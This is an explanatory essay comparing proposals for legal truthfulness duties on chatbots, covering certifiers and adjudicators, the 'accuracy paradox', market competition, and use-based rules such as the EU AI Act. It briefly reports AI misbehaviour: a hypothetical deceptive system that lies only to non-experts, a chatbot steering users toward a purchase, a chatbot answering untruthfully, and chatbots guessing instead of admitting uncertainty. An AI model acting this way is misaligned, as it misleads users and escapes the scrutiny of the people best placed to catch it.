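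The main difficulty is knowing when a provider has done enough. A company can nearly always reduce errors further by spending more or by having its chatbot decline more questions. If truthfulness outranked helpfulness, a chatbot that was 95% sure of a date might have to stay silent. Wachter and colleagues' proposal is closer to a principle for legislators than to a draft law. They set no acceptable error rate and name no regulator or penalty, though they say that providers could be liable for careless speech.

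Wachter and colleagues do not want any public or private body to be "the sole arbiter of truth", and Mittelstadt warns in the University of Oxford summary that companies' own safeguards already give a few firms too much power to decide what is true. They propose involving the public in training and fine-tuning. This could expose gaps on contested subjects that a company's staff would miss, but it would add nothing on the date of a treaty and might do harm on an unpopular scientific finding. A badly run consultation would also reduce truth to majority opinion, which Wachter and colleagues criticise chatbots for doing.

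### Certifiers and adjudicators

Evans and colleagues want stricter truthfulness standards for AI than for people, partly because laws against lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for software. They also expect high standards to be less burdensome for AI than for people, because a certifier can test a model before release and because losing the ability to say false things matters less for a chatbot than for a citizen.

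Three kinds of institution could share the work:

- **Certifiers** would test a system before release. They would need full access to it, and a way to ensure that the company released the same system they had tested.
- **Adjudicators** would rule on statements that people challenged after release. They would need a record of each statement and its context.
- **Testers** would try to make released systems state falsehoods and would publish the results, much as consumer groups test products.

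Adjudication alone would miss many errors, because users like the student who does not know that 1498 is wrong have no reason to report them. Keeping records also means storing private conversations, some about health or marriages. Evans and colleagues suggest automating part of the evaluation to protect privacy, but the records would still exist. Certification would avoid storing conversations, but a provider that changes its model every few weeks would need constant recertification.

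If the student did complain, the adjudicator would probably find a negligent falsehood. Responsibility would depend on where the error came from. The developer would be responsible if it had not trained the system well enough to be accurate. The museum would be responsible if it had set up the chatbot and given it a leaflet with the wrong year. If the chatbot had relied on a reputable encyclopedia that contained a misprint, nobody would be responsible, because relying on that source was reasonable.

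Evans and colleagues would make penalties rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood, but they do not specify what the penalties should be. The standard could be voluntary or compulsory. A company might display a certificate and lose it after repeated failures, or an app store might admit only certified systems. A government could also set the required level of truthfulness and license private regulators to enforce it. In the United States, a voluntary certificate would avoid most of the First Amendment problems that a compulsory standard would face.

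### The risk of capture and censorship

Evans and colleagues describe how their own proposal could go wrong. A government might appoint politically sympathetic adjudicators who declare disputed claims false. Later adjudicators might follow those decisions as precedents, or use AI systems that had passed the earlier tests, so the bias could outlast the government that introduced it. A certifier could require "brainwashed" systems, and an adjudicator could censor one claim at a time. Evans and colleagues also worry that controls on AI might spread to human speech.

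Honest institutions could also do damage. Evans and colleagues mention a health agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that Covid-19 was airborne, which was difficult to verify at the time. The World Health Organization had publicly called that claim false in March 2020. An adjudicator who relied on the leading authority could have penalised a chatbot for making a true statement.

Their main safeguard is to allow almost any claim if the system adds a suitable caveat. A chatbot could have said that the virus was probably airborne, provided it mentioned that health authorities disagreed. They would see it as a warning sign if a system were forbidden to express an opinion even with careful caveats. China's rules on forbidden political content fail that test because they have no exemption for statements with caveats.

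Evans and colleagues also want adjudicators to go back to the evidence instead of relying on precedent, and to mark many decisions as provisional. They are less sure how many institutions there should be. With several institutions, no single group could control the definition of truth, but a group would have more chances to capture one. Decentralised systems such as Wikipedia or prediction markets might be harder to capture.

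These safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it. They depend on the same governments that might abuse the system, and a government determined to control what chatbots say could leave them out. The safeguards are most convincing on subjects where little is politically at stake, and Evans and colleagues point out that many of the benefits would come from such subjects.

### The accuracy paradox

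Another objection is that greater accuracy might cause harm. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this the "accuracy paradox". They object to regulators treating accuracy as the main remedy for hallucination, though they do not oppose improving it.

One part of their argument is that people check less as accuracy rises. A simple model shows when this could leave users worse off. If e is the share of answers that are false and v is the share of false answers that users catch, then

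misleading answers = e × (1 − v)

Suppose 10% of answers are false and users catch half of them. Of every 1,000 answers, 50 mislead someone. If the provider then cuts the error rate to 1% and users become so trusting that they catch no errors, only 10 in 1,000 mislead anyone. The improvement would increase the number of misleading answers only if users had caught more than 90% of the errors beforehand, and very few people are that careful.

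Trust can still increase the total harm if it changes what people use the chatbot for. In the example, the number of misleading answers falls to a fifth. If users now ask about medicines instead of pub quizzes, and each misleading answer does ten times as much damage, the total harm doubles. Evans and colleagues anticipated this problem. They think the decline in frequent small harms could outweigh a few large ones, and that high-stakes uses need extra precautions whatever the general standard. This is a good reply, but it depends on people recognising when the stakes are high. An accuracy duty could also encourage chatbots to say "I don't know" more often, which would remind users that chatbots have limits.

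The student's case fits the objection well, because a student who has had 200 correct answers from a chatbot is unlikely to check the next one, and so copies the wrong date, 1498, into the essay. But the same student would have copied many more wrong dates from a less accurate chatbot.

The other main part of the argument concerns answers that mislead without being false. Li and colleagues cite user reports that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Whatever the cause, the product's name, price and link could all be correct and the answer could still steer the user towards a purchase. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4, when able to tailor its arguments to the individual, was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of cases. A test for false statements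 alone could miss this sort of influence.

The objection is strong against a duty that counts only false statements, such as a cap on the error rate. It is much weaker against the Oxford proposal, because careless speech already includes missing context, one-sided sources and a failure to express uncertainty. Evans and colleagues rely instead on follow-up questions. A user could ask whether a day of independent research would change their view, and a false reply would itself be a negligent falsehood. This works only if users think to ask and the system answers truthfully, and according to Winters, ChatGPT did not answer truthfully.

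Li and colleagues also fear that a legal duty would make chatbots repeat mainstream views, because those are the safest for a provider to defend, and that people who rely on chatbots lose the habit of thinking critically. They cite a study of 54 people in which those who wrote with a chatbot's help showed weaker brain connectivity, and one of 293 writers whose AI-assisted stories were more fluent but more alike. These findings are reasons for concern about using chatbots at all, but they don't show that accuracy is the cause, because neither study, as they describe it, compared a more accurate chatbot with a less accurate one. The caveat rule would also let a chatbot depart from the mainstream view, although a cautious provider might not use it that way.

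### Leaving correction to competition

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, questions whether false output needs direct regulation. Chatbots compete with one another and with newspapers, search engines and other sources. Zhang argues that enough competition can reduce the damage from misinformation and may remove some of it. Governments have a long record of overreacting to new communications technologies, and unnecessary rules can weaken the competition that would have corrected the errors.

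Zhang therefore rejects bans on types of content, licences for chatbots, rules on the choice of training data, and procedures that oblige providers to respond to complaints. Zhang prefers transparency, ways of tracing where content came from, audits, and measures to stop a few companies from dominating the market. But Zhang accepts that privacy and copyright need regulation because competition protects them less well.

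Courts would still have a role after someone had suffered real harm. They would apply a version of the Hand formula, which an American judge, Learned Hand, devised for negligence cases. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. The marginal version, which Zhang favours, applies the test to one additional precaution at a time. Suppose that checking every citation costs a provider $1 million a year. If the checks prevent 100 losses of $5,000 each, they save $500,000 and the provider may leave them out without being negligent. If they prevent 300 such losses, they save $1.5 million and leaving them out is negligent.

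The student would have no claim under this approach, because the wrong date caused no tangible harm. The student would discover the mistake only by consulting another source, such as an encyclopedia, a teacher or another chatbot. A second chatbot may be little help if it was trained on the same websites and repeats the mistake.

Evans and colleagues give three reasons why the market might supply too little truthfulness. Customers cannot pay to avoid errors they do not notice. Research on making models truthful benefits every company, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Part of the benefit of a truthful chatbot also goes to people who never use it. They compare this to corruption, which remains common in many countries even though customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms.

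Competition also corrects falsehoods less well in private conversations than in published articles. A newspaper's rivals can see its false claims and reply, but only the student sees the chatbot's answer. Evans and colleagues add that a deceptive system could lie only to those who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth, so the people best able to expose the falsehood would never see it.

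Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether competition makes chatbots more accurate. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined fewer questions and repeated more false claims over the year to August 2025. Companies were competing fiercely at the time, and one plausible reason for the change is that users dislike refusals. In 2026, however, OpenAI greatly reduced how often its models guessed on questions they could not answer, although no law limited such guessing. By then, independent tests had made it easy to compare how often models guessed. Competition seems to improve accuracy when someone measures it publicly, which supports Zhang's preference for transparency and audits more than leaving the market alone.

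### Regulating uses instead of models

Lawmakers could also attach accuracy duties to particular uses. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does this by requiring an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems but not from general chatbots. China's national standard similarly counts gross inaccuracy only against services such as those providing medical and financial information.

This approach lets a regulator decide which questions to test and how much error to tolerate once it knows what a system is for. The rules are also less burdensome, because they leave out poems, quizzes and casual questions. Wachter and colleagues themselves think it is easier to justify transferring a profession's duties to a specialised system. A chatbot that decides how urgently patients need treatment does much the same work as a nurse or doctor, so similar duties can reasonably apply to it. Evans and colleagues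 would go further in the most dangerous settings and require a minimum level of truthfulness even if no current system could reach it, which would keep AI out of those settings for now.

The approach fails when people use a general product for a high-risk purpose. Winters asked an ordinary chatbot, not a certified medical device, about his symptoms. If the duty depends only on what the provider intended, a company can avoid it by calling its product general-purpose. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by making the duty depend on what the user asks. DeepSeek agreed to show Italian users an extra warning when they ask about legal, medical or financial matters, so software can evidently recognise many such questions. It would miss some, and a harmless conversation about diet can gradually become medical advice.

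Wachter and colleagues also argue that a general chatbot is used in medicine, law, journalism and education at the same time, so if each field has its own duty to be truthful, the chatbot could be subject to a general one. This is a good reason to apply each field's standard to answers in that field, but a weaker reason to regulate answers in fields that have no such standard.

A rule based on use would not cover the treaty date, because a question about fifteenth-century diplomacy is not high-risk. Supporters would see this as a strength, since it lets regulators spend their time on medicine doses. Wachter and colleagues would see it as the main flaw, because they believe the damage comes from errors that each seem too small to matter but accumulate.

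### How the proposals compare

The table omits Li and colleagues because they mainly criticise other approaches. Its example of a rule based on use is Article 15 of the AI Act.

| | Wachter and colleagues | Evans and colleagues | Zhang | Rules for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Providers of general and specialised models and products built on them | The developer or the organisation using the system, depending on the cause | Providers | Providers of high-risk systems |
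| To whom? | Society as a whole | Users and the wider public | People who suffer tangible harm | Mainly the system's professional users and the people it affects |
| Result or means? | Means | Each answer counts, but errors that no current system could catch are excused | Means, judged by costs and benefits | A result for the system as a whole, not for each answer |
| Who judges truth? | An open process with public involvement | Certifiers, adjudicators or both | Readers who compare sources, and courts in cases of harm | Regulators, using technical standards |
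| Sanction | None specified, though liability is possible | Left open, but rising sharply with severity | Damages | Fines |

Only Evans and colleagues would have someone rule on the answer 1498 itself. Even they would probably impose only a light penalty, because a date four years out is a small error and they are mainly concerned with severe falsehoods. The student would be unlikely to receive anything under any of the four.
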